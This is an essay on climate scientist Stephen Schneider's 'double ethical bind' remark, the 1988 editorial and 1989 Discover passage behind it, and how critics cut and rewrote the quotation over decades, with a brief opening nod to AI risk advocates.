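# Effective or honest? Stephen Schneider's "double ethical bind" in climate communication and what it teaches AI risk advocates

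## What did Stephen Schneider say in 1989, and what was he talking about?

The American climate scientist Stephen Schneider (1945–2010) used the term "double ethical bind" for a conflict he faced whenever he talked to the public about global warming. As a scientist he owed his listeners every doubt about what he was telling them, but as a citizen he also wanted them to support action against a danger, and the news reports through which he could reach them had little room for doubts. He described the conflict in an interview for the October 1989 issue of the American science magazine *Discover*, where he spoke of a balance "between being effective and being honest" and said he hoped that meant being both. Critics of climate science have quoted the remark ever since, usually in part, as a confession that climate scientists exaggerate on purpose. People who now warn that advanced artificial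 intelligence could cause a catastrophe also have to decide how much doubt to include in a warning when most listeners will hear only a few seconds of it.

### A climate modeller in public

Schneider took a degree in mechanical engineering at Columbia University in 1966 and a doctorate in plasma physics there in 1971. Santer and Ehrlich (2014) write in *Stephen Schneider*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, that seminars Schneider attended as a student drew him to climate models, the computer programs that simulate the atmosphere and oceans. He later recalled the thrill of holding, in a box of punched cards, "the capacity to simulate the Earth, polluted or not". He moved to the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Boulder, Colorado, in 1972 and to Stanford University in 1992.

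Two pieces of his research bear on what he later told reporters. In the late 1970s he and three colleagues worked on what modellers call the signal-to-noise problem, which is how large a warming trend must grow before anyone can distinguish it from ordinary swings in the weather. He therefore knew better than most why one hot summer proves little. In the 1980s he helped to lower estimates of "nuclear winter", the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war. Early calculations had put the summer temperature drop over northern land at 25–30°C. Schneider's group used fuller models and by 1988 had reduced the figure to 5–15°C, though he and his co-author Starley Thompson still thought the indirect effects of such a war might threaten more people than the explosions. Santer and Ehrlich offer this work as an answer to those who called him an alarmist. It is good evidence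 of how he did research but weaker evidence of how he talked on television, and their memoir is friendly (Ehrlich was a Stanford colleague who had joined him in public disputes).

Schneider often appeared on television, on programmes ranging from Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show* to the news programme *Nightline*. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's obituary, *Stephen Schneider* (2010), few American households would have recognised him, but science journalists treated him as a celebrity. He also founded the journal *Climatic Change*, whose first issue appeared in March 1977. He wanted researchers to use it to explain the essence of their work to people outside their field. In 1988, as its editor, he used it to write about how scientists explain things.

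### The summer of 1988

In the summer of 1988, the United States had heat, drought and forest fires, and by July the greenhouse effect (the warming caused by carbon dioxide and other heat-trapping gases) was on the covers of news magazines. Reporters, politicians and business groups wanted to know whether it had caused the extreme weather. Schneider (1988) responded to the coverage in *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, a three-page editorial for *Climatic Change*. He had argued for years that human emissions could bring large changes of climate by the middle of the next century, and he was pleased that the idea had finally spread beyond universities and government offices. He was much less pleased with how it had spread, because most stories had hardly any science in them. Television reports explained the greenhouse effect with about ten seconds of coloured arrows and spent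 the rest of the time showing withered crops and dried-up rivers.

The better reports mentioned that scientists disagreed about attributing one year's weather to a global trend. They had good reason to disagree, since a displaced jet stream had sent storms north into Canada and was the more immediate cause of the drought in May and June. One of Schneider's colleagues suspected that unusually cold water in the equatorial Pacific had displaced the jet stream. But few reports separated what most researchers accepted from what they regarded as speculation, and Schneider thought the link between local heat and global warming was gaining credibility simply because people kept asserting it. He worried that if the next summer turned out cold and wet, as it easily might, the public could lose interest and scientists could lose "some of our credibility as well".

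He then turned to the general problem, and used the phrase "double ethical bind" a year before the interview. Scientists have no equivalent of the doctor's Hippocratic oath, he wrote, but most of them feel bound to the scientific method, which means testing ideas repeatedly and watching for false ones. In public, they express that commitment through caveats, which are stated doubts, conditions or limits attached to a claim, such as "if emissions keep rising" or "the models disagree about rainfall".

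But Schneider said that most scientists, like everybody else, also want to see the world become a better place, which here meant limiting the harm from a changing climate. He saw that acting on this wish amounts to advancing one's own view of the world, and he thought that anyone who does so has a duty to be open about their values and to work to promote them. A twenty-second spot on national television might reach 50 million Americans, he wrote, but it leaves no time for hedged statements. Twenty seconds is about fifty words at an ordinary speaking pace, and such a short excerpt from a speaker in a news report is usually called a soundbite. Scientists who insist on every caveat will not get the spot, and they will not influence the public if they stay out of the media.

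In 1988 Schneider defined the bind as "groping to find the balance between being effective and being honest". He offered no formula for the balance because he thought that, like other ethical questions, it forced trade-offs between things worth having. He recommended that scientists experiment with familiar phrases and images to find ones that distort a complicated subject as little as possible (his own favourite compared a summer's weather to a throw of dice that might be loaded). He also pointed out that if people waited for more data, they would have to adapt to a larger change than if they had cut some emissions early. He added that whether the evidence was already strong enough to act on was a value judgement that experiments could not settle.

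Schneider was harshest on colleagues who preferred not to face the bind. He argued that avoiding it doesn't make it go away and leaves other people to describe their science. If some of those people do so in ways the scientists dislike, the scientists are "partially" to blame. He ended the editorial by asking readers to send in better metaphors.

In a paper that the climatologist Judith Curry quotes at length on her blog, the communication scholar Chris Russill gives Schneider's two ethical requirements as being honest about one's values and accepting that scientists must fit in with the way the media work. The editorial includes the first requirement, but there Schneider describes fitting in with the media as a condition that broadcasters impose on anyone who wants airtime. He did not call it a duty. The difference matters to whether he was recommending the loss of caveats or complaining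 about it.

### The passage in *Discover*

The interview came a year later. The writer Jonathan Schell quoted Schneider in "Our Fragile Earth", an article in the October 1989 issue of *Discover* (pp. 45–48). The wording below follows the text Schneider reprinted in *Don't Bet All Environmental Changes Will Be Beneficial* (1996), his reply in the American Physical Society's newsletter to a critic who had misquoted him. Schneider was defending himself, so he is not the ideal source for his own words, but his reprint keeps the sentences that do him most harm. The version in ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) is also nearly the same, with only trivial differences such as "means getting" where Schneider has "entails getting".

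The passage has nine sentences. With numbers added, they go as follows.

1. The scientific method binds scientists ethically. It is as if they had promised to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but", and so they must include "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts".
2. On the other hand, scientists are "human beings as well".
3. Like most people they would like a better world, which in this case means working to reduce the risk of "potentially disastrous climatic change".
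4. For that they need broad support, and have "to capture the public's imagination".
5. That, "of course, entails getting loads of media coverage".
6. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements", and also "make little mention of any doubts we might have".
7. No formula can solve this "double ethical bind", in which scientists often find themselves.
8. Each scientist has to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest".
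9. "I hope that means being both."

In sentence 1, Schneider borrows the oath of a court witness. This sets a very high standard and makes his dilemma harder before he has mentioned the media. A witness who answers every question truthfully can still break the promise to tell the whole truth by leaving something out. By that standard, the silence about doubts in sentence 6 is a failure even if everything the scientist says is accurate.

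Sentences 2 to 6 form a chain of means and ends. A better world requires less risk, which requires public support, which requires media coverage, which requires drama and little mention of doubts. Only the wish for a better world is about values. The rest are claims about how politics and journalism work, and any of them might be wrong. For instance, a scientist might win support without mass coverage, or get coverage without frightening anyone. Schneider, who included himself in the "we", stated these claims flatly, with an "of course" and a "have to", and a hostile reader could easily take the "have to" as an instruction.

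But in sentences 7 and 8 Schneider leaves the decision to each scientist, which would make little sense if sentence 6 had already settled it. By using the word "balance," he concedes that scientists may have to give up some honesty to be effective, or some effectiveness to be honest. He also hopes they can be "both" without giving up either. These two ideas are slightly at odds, and he doesn't reconcile them in the passage.

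The interview is shorter and cruder than the editorial. In 1988 Schneider wrote that promoting concern "usually means offering few caveats". In 1989 he spoke of scary scenarios and dramatic statements. The interview left out two of the editorial's safeguards, the duty to declare one's values and the warning that a cool summer could cost scientists their credibility. It also left out the twenty-second television spot, which had explained where the pressure came from. Readers who saw the remark only in *Discover* had to guess at all this. The interview added the last sentence, but Schneider had already expressed the thought behind it in the editorial, where he scolded scientists for turning away from attempts "to communicate honestly and effectively in public". He wrote that before the interview, so he was not responding to accusations about it.

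In his 1996 reply, Schneider wrote that he had been complaining about "soundbite science and journalism", in which nobody gets enough time either to go through the caveats or to lay out all the plausible threats. On this account, the shortage of time hurts effectiveness as well as honesty. The reprint leaves out Schell's question and the paragraphs around the passage, so we can't confirm from the interview alone that the two men were discussing soundbites. The editorial makes it likely, because it uses the same phrase, makes the same two-sided argument, and is plainly about how television covered the greenhouse effect in the summer of 1988.

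Curry (2011), in *Stephen Schneider and the "Double Ethical Bind" of Climate Change Communication*, argues that the bind arises when scientists try to influence the public and policy, and that those who only discuss their latest findings escape it. She sees this as one reason why advocacy by scientists causes trouble. She is right that the second half of the conflict comes from advocacy, since Schneider's own argument depends on the wish to reduce a danger. But a researcher with no view on policy who was asked in July 1988 whether the greenhouse effect had caused the drought also had twenty seconds to reply, and also had to leave out most of the answer. The advocate has an additional motive for leaving out one part and keeping another. Schneider did not think the remedy was for scientists to give up trying to influence policy. At the top of his old website, Stanford University's *Understanding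 and Solving the Climate Change Problem*, he says scientists should not "hang up our citizenship at the door of a public meeting".

### The earlier quarrel over whether to warn at all

Some of his elders had thought that scientists should do that, at least until they knew more. The historian Gabriel Henderson has written about the dispute in a dissertation, *Raising the Alarm* (2014), and an article, *The Dilemma of Reticence* (2014), whose subtitle dates the dispute to 1971–1976. Schneider's chief opponent was Helmut Landsberg, born in 1906, who had run the climatology office of the US Weather Bureau and been president of the American Geophysical Union. Landsberg had learned caution early, first as a student of earthquakes and then as a wartime meteorologist, when he saw salesmen, whom he compared to court astrologers, impress the military with worthless long-range forecasts.

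By the early 1970s the climate had become a matter of public concern. The American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change* (2026) recounts that a series of droughts suggested to many people that industry was already doing damage, while experts argued over what pollution would do. Schneider's first paper on the question, in 1971, had pointed towards cooling, but he soon corrected it. In 1976, at about thirty, he published *The Genesis Strategy*, a popular book written with Lynne Mesirow. The title refers to the biblical Joseph, who stored grain in good years for the bad ones, and the book called for food reserves and other protection against a changeable climate. According to the Irish Examiner's *Sixty years of climate change warnings*, Schneider wanted to make people pay attention while keeping clear of both the "prophets of doom" and the "Pollyannas". The book earned him the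 invitation to Carson's show, which annoyed some older scientists.

In the preface, Schneider described a television reporter asking him whether scientists cry wolf too often. The reporter wanted a definite answer, but Schneider could give only odds. He defended doing so, arguing that people don't need to know which tree the wolf is behind to start deciding on precautions; it is enough to know that wolves probably live in the forest. His main fear was that some wolves would attack long before scientists were certain enough for politicians to make hard decisions.

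Landsberg reviewed the book that September and disliked nearly all of it. Henderson reports that he accused Schneider of relying on newspaper articles and of giving thin information "the mantle of scientific authority". He thought a proposal for a fourth branch of government to handle science and technology was naive, and suggested that Schneider run for office, or else go to fewer meetings and read more journals. More seriously, he did not believe that the climate models of 1976 were fit to guide political decisions, and he thought that nothing would ruin scientists' credibility faster than using the models that way. In a talk in Boston the same year, he said that climatology had about as many hypotheses as investigators. Scientists should keep watch, he said, but vigilance was "not a license to 'cry wolf' continuously". Jule Charney, a pioneer of computer weather forecasting, was ruder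 in private, writing to one correspondent that speculation like Schneider's misled the public and harmed the field.

Landsberg and Schneider disagreed less about uncertainty than this exchange suggests. Landsberg wanted decision-makers to receive a precise estimate of the doubt, and did not ask for certainty before anyone acted. Schneider had answered his reporter with a probability. They disagreed about which mistake to fear more. Schneider worried more about a late alarm, while Landsberg thought that if a young science cried wolf once, nobody would listen when it had something solid to report. Henderson reads the dispute as partly about values, which seems right, since no measurement available in 1976 could have settled how to weigh a loss of trust against a loss of time. Schneider later either accepted Landsberg's point or reached it independently. The worry in the 1988 editorial that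 a cold, wet summer would make scientists look foolish is almost exactly Landsberg's argument.

At a congressional hearing in the early years of the Reagan administration, Al Gore, then a congressman, asked Schneider what tone would convey urgency without sounding alarmist. Schneider replied, as Henderson quotes him, that experts could list the possibilities and the uncertainties, but that calling the problem urgent, or calling someone an alarmist, was "a value judgment" that depended on how much a person feared the risk and how much they feared the cost of preventing it. He felt some urgency himself, in the sense that he wanted to keep options open, but he called talk of a catastrophe that would eliminate all life "absolutely unwarranted".

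Landsberg died in December 1985. Schneider asked three eminent climatologists to write about him for *Climatic Change*. In his introduction to *Three essays of remembrance on the life of Helmut Landsberg*, Schneider wrote that he had profited from Landsberg's "example as a cautious scientist". He had kept sending Landsberg manuscripts to review, and found the reviews sometimes sharp and always fair.

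## How was the remark cut and rewritten as it was repeated?

Landsberg had questioned Schneider's judgement, but within two months of the *Discover* interview, critics were using it to question his honesty. On 22 November 1989 the *Detroit News* ran an editorial, "Loads of Media Coverage", based on a shortened version of the passage. deirdre (2015) posted a transcript on Metabunk, a forum for checking dubious claims.

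The editorial writer kept the start of sentence 1, where Schneider says that scientists are "ethically bound to the scientific method", but cut the rest, where he explains that this means telling the whole truth and including every caveat. The writer also cut sentence 7, about the double ethical bind, and sentence 9, about the hope of being "both", and reduced sentence 3, about wanting a better world, to a phrase about averting the risk. Dots marked the gaps in the middle, but the editorial did not indicate that Schneider had gone on speaking after the word "honest".

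Cutting the second half of sentence 1 removes nearly all of the conflict. In the full passage, Schneider says that scientists have a duty to disclose their doubts, but readers in Detroit saw only his reasons for keeping quiet about them. The newspaper advised them to remember the quote whenever the evening news carried an environmental scare, and concluded that honesty was apparently "no longer the test of a good scientist".

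ClimateSight attributes a slightly different text to the *Detroit News*. That version has no ellipses and lacks sentence 3, so "To do that" refers to nothing. deirdre's transcript is probably the better copy, because it includes the newspaper's own commentary and some of the transcript's odd wording reappears in versions from the 1990s.

Schneider wrote a reply to the newspaper, but it did not stop the copying. The Swedish climate blog Uppsalainitiativet (2014) quotes him as denying that he had ever believed "that truth should be abandoned for a good cause". He asked what cause could be more compelling than making the horrors of nuclear war better known. He was presumably thinking of his work on nuclear winter, where he had published figures that made those horrors look smaller.

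### Tracing the copies by their mistakes

*An Inclusive Litany*, a collection of quotations, makes almost the opposite cut. Its entry for 4 August 1994 gives sentences 1 to 6 nearly word for word, including the duty to tell the whole truth, and correctly cites Schell's article. It then stops, without an ellipsis, before the sentences about the bind, the balance and the hope. The cut makes Schneider's description of a pressure on scientists read as his conclusion about what they should do. The next items on the page encourage that reading. They include a remark by the American official Timothy Wirth that the global-warming issue was worth riding even if the theory was wrong, and a reporter's boast of being "crafty" about finding people to voice the reporter's own opinions.

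Scholars work out which manuscript a scribe copied from by looking for shared mistakes, and the method works quite well here. In *Discover*, Schneider spoke of "any doubts we might have". The *Detroit News* printed "any doubts one might have" and added "some" before "scary scenarios". Both mistakes appeared in a March 1996 discussion on Usenet, an early system of internet message boards. Shearer (1996) started the discussion with *Demonizing S. Schneider*, which reproduced Schneider's praise for a 1976 book about global cooling. Six days later, Andrew Russell called Schneider a self-confessed liar and posted the quotation as proof.

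Russell's version starts at sentence 4, so it omits the duty to the truth. It also gives the remark a new origin, a "1989 Smithsonian conference on environmentalism", so a reader who looked for it in the records of such a conference would not have found it. Others were evidently posting the quote too. The next day Rich Puchalsky suggested measuring how polluted the newsgroup had become by counting appearances of the "Smithsonian" quote, and put the total for 1996 at about eight so far.

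The same slips appear in a version by the Australian climate sceptic John Daly, which the economist John Quiggin reproduced years later. In *Honest, or effective?*, Quiggin (2003) pointed out that Daly had left out some sentences and run others together without marking the changes. Daly's text even has the *Detroit News*'s stray comma after "effective". Daly and Russell probably both used versions derived from the editorial, though all three texts could have come from a common source that nobody has identified.

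### Julian Simon's extra words

Julian Simon's copy came by a different route. Simon, a business professor at the University of Maryland, argued that almost every measure of human welfare was improving. His text keeps Schneider's "entails" and "the public's imagination", where the Detroit editorial has "means" and "the public imagination". But it also contains the most damaging change anyone made to the passage.

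Simon and Schneider had already quarrelled about the remark in person. In November 1995 they appeared on *Lateline*, an Australian television news programme, to argue about a bet on environmental trends. In a segment that the programme never broadcast, Simon accused Schneider of advocating exaggeration and cited the *Discover* interview as evidence. Schneider, whose account of the exchange is the only one, later wrote that he told Simon at the time that the quotation was incomplete and badly out of context.

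Four months later, in March 1996, Simon published an essay on the back page of *APS News*, the newsletter of the American Physical Society. Bob Park had asked him whether people who predict disaster might have helped to prevent it. In *Resources and Population*, Simon replied that he did not criticise people for honest warnings, even mistaken ones, but that some forecasts were "knowingly exaggerated or false". His only evidence was a quotation from Schneider, which began "Scientist should consider stretching the truth to get some broad base support".

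Schneider never said the first six words. They replaced "To do that we need", which had linked the search for support to the aim of reducing a danger. With advice to lie in place of that link, the scary scenarios and the silence about doubts read like ways to follow the advice. Simon, who ended his essay by calling the profession of truth "humanity's best hope", marked the gap where the "bind" sentence had been and left out Schneider's closing hope.

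After the issue had gone to press, Simon told the editor that the quotation was wrong. The society offered Schneider space to respond, and his reply appeared in the August/September issue. Quiggin describes a more hostile exchange, writing that Schneider "demanded and received" the right to a correction and, in a later post, that he forced Simon to retract. Schneider's own account is milder, and it is more credible because he had every reason to be hard on Simon.

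DeSmog, a website that tracks climate sceptics, compares several versions of the remark and concludes that Simon lied, but the evidence about the six added words doesn't firmly support that conclusion. Simon's text is careless throughout ("Scientist should", "broad base support", "little mention about any doubts"), and the six words could be somebody's summary of the remark, put inside the quotation marks by mistake when he or someone before him was taking notes. He also reported the mistake himself, which counts a little in his favour. He has less excuse for the omissions. If Schneider's account of the *Lateline* debate is right, Simon knew about the missing context months before he published. Schneider also complained that even the "correct quote" Simon offered afterwards was partial.

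In his reply Schneider printed all nine sentences. He italicized the parts Simon had used and put square brackets around the words he had never said. He wrote that his accusers almost always left out the last line and the phrase "double ethical bind", and that they ignored the remedies he had proposed. He said he had campaigned in speeches and articles against the idea that ends justify means, and he mentioned a 1991 award for improving public understanding of science. In a dig at Simon, who had freely used words such as "any", "all" and "every", he ended by recommending that confused readers turn to the big scientific assessments, where such words are rare.

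### Lomborg's footnote and the British press

Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist and admirer of Simon, brought the remark to a much larger audience. In *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), he argued that environmentalists had made the state of the world sound far worse than it was. Quiggin reports that Lomborg used a short version of the quotation but gave the full text in a footnote.

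In January 2002 the magazine *Scientific American* published four experts' attacks on the book, including one by Schneider. In a long rebuttal, Lomborg quoted the remark again and wondered whether the magazine's editor, John Rennie, had taken it as editorial advice. Scientific American's *A Response to Lomborg's Rebuttal* says that Lomborg usually left off the end of the quotation or buried it in a footnote. Quiggin, a critic of Lomborg, treated the same footnote as a sign of care. Both have a point. Lomborg gave his readers a way to check him, which hardly anyone else who repeated the remark did, but a reader who copies a quotation from the body of a book is unlikely to copy the footnote too.

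*The Economist*, which thought well of the book, also quoted the remark in a 2002 editorial. It began the quotation at sentence 2, omitting the scientist's duty to tell the whole truth, ended it at "honest", and marked the gaps in between. Straight after the quotation, an explanation beginning "In other words" presented the remark as advice to balance the truth against "telling necessary lies", though Schneider had not mentioned lies.

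A few months later, Schneider gave a lecture to scientists on why they should talk to the public. He warned them that opponents might distort what they said, and showed them *The Economist*'s version of his remark beside the full one. Natasha Loder, who wrote for *The Economist*, was in the audience. After he died, she apologised on her personal blog in *Sorry Stephen* (Loder, 2010), though she had played no part in the editorial. When a reader called her post an institutional *mea culpa*, she replied that it was not, and that she wished the world worked that way.

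On 19 September 2003, the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, a British weekly for academics, published *No grey areas in a green's world*, an article about scientists who had fallen out with environmental groups. Bunting (2003) wrote that hundreds of publications had repeated Schneider's remark, from *The Economist* to a taxidermy website. He told readers that the words about stretching the truth were invented, and he restored the ending. Schneider told him that the sentence about scary scenarios had been a tongue-in-cheek caricature of dealing with the media, a claim he had not made in his 1996 reply. He also complained to Bunting about "greens who want to scare the hell out of you".

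Two years later the same weekly printed a mangled version. In an article about the uses of fear, the sociologist Frank Furedi wrote that Schneider had "justified the distortion of evidence". He quoted Schneider as saying that "Because we are not just scientists but human beings" we need to capture the public imagination, and that we have to offer scary scenarios and say little about our doubts. The word "Because" is not in the original, and it turns being human from something that conflicts with being a scientist into an excuse. Furedi's version also leaves out the sentence about balance, so Schneider seems to feel no tension.

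In a later post, *Google and the quote doctors*, Quiggin (writing as John Q, 2005) searched for the exact pattern of misquotation in Furedi's article and found it in a February 2005 *Guardian* article by the British politician Dick Taverne. The link between Taverne and Furedi looks solid, because two people are unlikely to make the same set of changes independently. Quiggin only guessed at the earlier steps, from Lomborg to *The Economist* to Taverne. His guess is reasonable, since *The Economist* and Furedi start the quotation at the same sentence, but the word "Because" does not appear in *The Economist*, so somebody must have added it later. If Quiggin is right, the full text was lost at the first step, when *The Economist* took Lomborg's extract without his footnote.

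Furedi used the quotation as his evidence when he accused a named scientist of defending distortion, so the ellipsis in it matters. One of Quiggin's readers thought it was an odd thing to pick on, since the article was 1,800 words long and covered topics from stalking to super-volcanoes.

In 2003, Quiggin mistakenly named Simon as the first person to use the remark in public. The Detroit editorial had appeared more than six years before Simon's use. By 2005, Quiggin was calling Simon's only "an early hostile use".

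### The invented words come back

In 2014 the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British think tank that opposes much of mainstream climate policy, published an essay on ethics by Peter Lee of the University of Portsmouth. Lee treated the remark as a sign that scientists no longer separated the pursuit of knowledge from politics, and wrote that it had invited them "to dilute or violate the ethics of scientific practice". Schneider had been talking about interviews and television, and neither the remark nor the 1988 editorial behind it contains any advice on how to do research. The blog Uppsalainitiativet notes that Lee cited the *Detroit News* exchange as his source and argues that he must therefore have seen Schneider's denial. It allows that Lee may not have believed the denial, but says he should then have told his readers about it.

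In a legal brief that August, David Schnare and his co-author Riches presented the passage as Schneider's "now infamous suggestion to his colleagues". In DeSmog's transcription, they have Schneider saying that "scientists should consider stretching the truth" to get support, words that Simon had reported as an error 18 years earlier.

Schnare and Riches cannot have taken the passage from Simon's essay, because their brief includes sentences 1, 2, 3 and 7, which Simon left out. Their footnote cites Schneider's 1996 reply. On the cited page, Schneider put the words he disowned in square brackets in the middle of sentence 4, just after explaining that the brackets marked what he did not say.

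The brief's version of the sentence on that page removes the brackets, deletes "we need", changes a capital S to lowercase and omits the closing hope. According to DeSmog, the brief emphasized the invented words and attributed the emphasis to Schneider in a footnote. The rewording could have been a mistake, but only if someone edited the sentence without reading the paragraph above it. A hurried lawyer might have taken the brackets for the kind editors use to fill in a missing word, and the online copy of Schneider's reply has lost the italics that would have made his system clearer.

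Later writers kept using shorter versions without the invented wording. In August 2015, deirdre found one on a political website, where the writer used it to support a claim that researchers bend their science to please their funders. The writer joined sentence 6 directly to sentence 8, with no ellipsis to mark the missing "bind" sentence.

*Apocalypse Abuse and 'Climate Doomism'* (Bailey, 2017), in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, did better. It discussed a magazine article on the worst that climate change could do, which several climate scientists had criticised as too bleak. Bailey said that Schneider had "notoriously argued" for scary scenarios, but quoted in full the sentences on the double ethical bind, the balance between being effective and being honest, and the hope of being both. He used the remark to suggest that the scientists thought the article had got the balance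 wrong, which is quite close to the use Schneider intended. But he began the quotation at sentence 6, leaving out the duty to tell the whole truth and the need for media coverage, which Schneider gave as the reason for the scary scenarios.

The table shows these versions by sentence number. The last column covers only gaps inside the quotation, because by convention writers don't have to mark what they leave out before or after it.

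| Version | Keeps | Drops | Adds or changes | Gaps marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detroit News*, 1989 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8; parts of 1 and 3 | 7, 9 | "any doubts one might have" | Yes |
| *An Inclusive Litany*, 1994 | 1–6 | 7, 8, 9 | Trivial changes | No gaps |
| Russell on Usenet, 1996 | 4, 5, 6, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 9 | A false origin | Yes |
| Simon, 1996 | 5, 6, 8; part of 4 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 9 | "Scientist should consider stretching the truth" | Yes |
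| *The Economist*, 2002 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8; part of 3 | 1, 7, 9 | Nothing inside the quotation | Yes |
| Daly, by 2003 | Parts of 4, 6 and 8 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Joins 4 to 6 | No |
| Furedi, 2005 | 2; parts of 4 and 6 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 9 | "Because" | Some |
| Schnare and Riches, 2014 | 1–8 | 9 | "scientists should consider stretching the truth" | No gaps |
| Political website, 2015 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 1, 2, 7, 9 | Trivial changes | No |
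| Bailey, 2017 | 6–9 | 1–5 | Nothing | No gaps |

All ten writers kept at least part of sentence 6, which mentions scary scenarios, but only Bailey kept the last sentence. A writer can drop that sentence without breaking any rule about ellipses, because it comes at the end of the quotation. Simon and *The Economist* used ellipses to mark their cuts within the quotation, but their readers still could not tell that Schneider hoped to be both effective and honest.

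### Why the short version spread

Being short must have helped the cut version spread. The full passage has about 170 words and takes more than a minute to read aloud. Daly's version has about 40 and would fit into the 20-second television spot that Schneider had complained about.

The short version also sounds like a confession. A critic who wants to show that climate scientists exaggerate would normally have to compare their forecasts with what happened, which is slow and might not support the claim. In this quotation, a prominent scientist seems to admit it for the whole profession ("we have to"). Much of that impression comes from the word "honest". In his book *Global Warming*, published the same month as the interview, Schneider described the same dilemma as one of "balancing effectiveness against full disclosure", which describes leaving out caveats more exactly and is far less useful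 to an opponent. The *Detroit News* named the book under its quotation but took the wording from the magazine.

The quotation was hard to check at first. *Discover* was a printed magazine, and Quiggin searched online for the interview without success in 2003 and again in 2005, when one of his readers supplied the exact reference. Anyone who met the quotation on Usenet in 1996 would have needed a library, and Russell's readers would have looked there for a conference instead of a magazine interview. But this excuse weakened as the web grew. Schneider's reply to Simon, which included the complete passage, was on the American Physical Society's website, and Schneider posted an explanation on his own site. Quiggin complained that people who repeated the quotation had not taken "the simple precaution of a Google check".

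In 2009, the student who wrote the blog ClimateSight saw the cut version in a YouTube comment and assumed that someone had made it up. She searched for the exact words and got thousands of hits, all of them on blogs or in newspaper editorials. Most people would have taken that many hits as confirmation that the quote was real. She emailed Schneider, who had been correcting it for twenty years. He confirmed that it was "a major misquote" and sent her to his website.

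Quiggin enjoyed the irony that Schneider's accusers had kept the simplified, dramatic parts of his remark and dropped the caveats. The charge fits Simon, if he had heard the objection before he went to print, and it fits the 2014 brief, which cited the page with the full text. It is less fair to someone who copied forty words from a website in good faith. Several of Quiggin's readers, with the complete passage in front of them, replied that they saw no real difference between it and the shortened version.

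## Does the full passage clear him?

The full passage clears Schneider of telling scientists to lie, but not of suggesting that they may have to keep quiet about some of their doubts. That suggestion bothered many of the people who had read the whole passage. Some of them accepted that humans were warming the climate, and their objections are harder to answer than those based on the shortened quotation.

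### Complaint, temptation or permission

Readers of the full nine-sentence passage have interpreted it as a complaint about how the media work, a description of a temptation, or permission to shade the truth.

In his 1996 reply, Schneider wrote that he had been expressing disdain for a process that "imposes the double ethical bind" on everyone who ventures into the popular media. The words "have to", "bind" and "find ourselves in" support him, because they suit someone stuck with rules he didn't make. *Farewell to a Friend, Stephen Schneider* (Partridge, 2010) quotes the same complaint from his web essay "Mediarology", where he warns that a reporter determined to "get both sides" will put a scientist's views into one of two boxes, "we're worried" or "it will all be OK". But in *Discover* he didn't criticise anybody. He mentioned "loads of media coverage" as something to get, and said "of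 course" where someone complaining might have said "unfortunately".

Schneider seems to have thought of persuasion as a second duty, so he would not simply have told scientists to resist it. Loder, the *Economist* journalist who apologised to him after his death, took the remark as a warning about temptation. On her reading, scientists want, as human beings, to argue passionately and ignore the caveats, but as scientists they have to work differently. The phrases "human beings as well" and "like most people" do sound like the start of a confession, but Schneider called the bind doubly *ethical*, and a temptation would involve only one ethical duty, to resist it. In the 1988 editorial he had said that scientists ought to put effort into promoting their view of the world. In Stanford Law School's *Advocating Science*, a former student recalls that he liked to ask his classes whether "scientist-advocate"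 was an oxymoron, since the ideal scientist is neutral and the ideal advocate is a zealous champion.

*The Economist* had read the remark as permission to tell "necessary lies". A commenter called jet, writing under Quiggin's 2005 post, paraphrased it as advice to lie only when you really need to. In support of this reading, "So we have to" introduces a list of things to do, and Schneider then leaves each scientist to decide how far to go. He never tells them not to do these things. But a scientist could do everything on the list (choose frightening scenarios, simplify, say little about doubts) without making a false statement, so Schneider is at most permitting scientists to be selective.

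### The case against the whole text

The best critic in that discussion was Steve LaBonne, who described himself as a forensic scientist and as "very far from being" a global warming denialist. He testified in court for a living, and said he made a point of volunteering the limits of his results before cross-examination. He thought Schneider had said something dumb, and that the missing sentences did not change that.

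One problem is that Schneider says "we have to". The phrase introduces the conclusion of an argument whose steps he seems to accept, and he includes himself in the "we". A commenter called Ray answered this well. Anyone who reads "we have to offer up scary scenarios" as an instruction must also read "we must include all the doubts" as one, and nobody can obey both. It makes more sense to read the two statements as two sides of a conflict. That deals with sentence 6, but it then matters more how Schneider resolves the conflict, and he does so with the word "balance".

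The clearest objection to "balance" came from a commenter called Slocum, who accepted global warming but doubted its most extreme scenarios. Slocum thought Schneider should have told scientists to be as effective as they could within the bounds of honesty. A scientist following that rule would reject every misleading statement and pick the most persuasive of the rest, whereas one who balanced effectiveness against honesty might accept a slightly misleading statement if it were much more persuasive. A post on Curry's blog (2014) likewise argued that for scientists "there is no such thing as a balance" between the two. It said climate scientists face an ordinary choice between keeping their standards and sacrificing them, and that "double ethical bind" is the wrong name for it.

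This would settle the matter if honesty meant only saying nothing misleading. But in sentence 1 Schneider says it means including *all* the doubts, which nobody can do in twenty seconds. A scientist who treated that standard as absolute would have to turn the interview down. LaBonne accepted something close to this, and said that scientists who can't talk to a reporter without misleading people shouldn't talk to reporters. Other commenters pointed out that an expert witness may get hours to explain a result, while a scientist on television gets a sentence. Loder quotes Schneider as saying that staying away "is not taking the high road", only passing the buck.

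The words "I hope" also count against Schneider, because people hope for things they can't control, such as good weather, and they can control whether they are honest. LaBonne said he would have had no quarrel with Schneider if he had called these things temptations that scientists must resist. Ray made fun of this, asking whether Schneider should have issued a decree to every scientist on every planet. Although Schneider was talking partly about colleagues, and "hope" is a natural word for what other people will do, he had said "must" on behalf of all scientists in sentence 1 and could have said it again in sentence 9.

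Another commenter suggested a test that doesn't depend on any one word. He asked whether scientists convinced that nuclear power was safe would be justified in making simplified, dramatic statements about its safety and rarely mentioning their doubts. John Emerson, one of Schneider's keenest defenders in the discussion, said yes, and added that they already did it. Many people who find the climate version harmless would probably object to that answer, which suggests that some of their tolerance comes from agreeing with the cause.

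### The case for him

Schneider's defenders can start with the order of his sentences. He began with a strict duty to tell the whole truth and ended by hoping that scientists would be both effective and honest. Someone looking for an excuse to exaggerate would have had no reason to set such a high standard, or to mention one at all.

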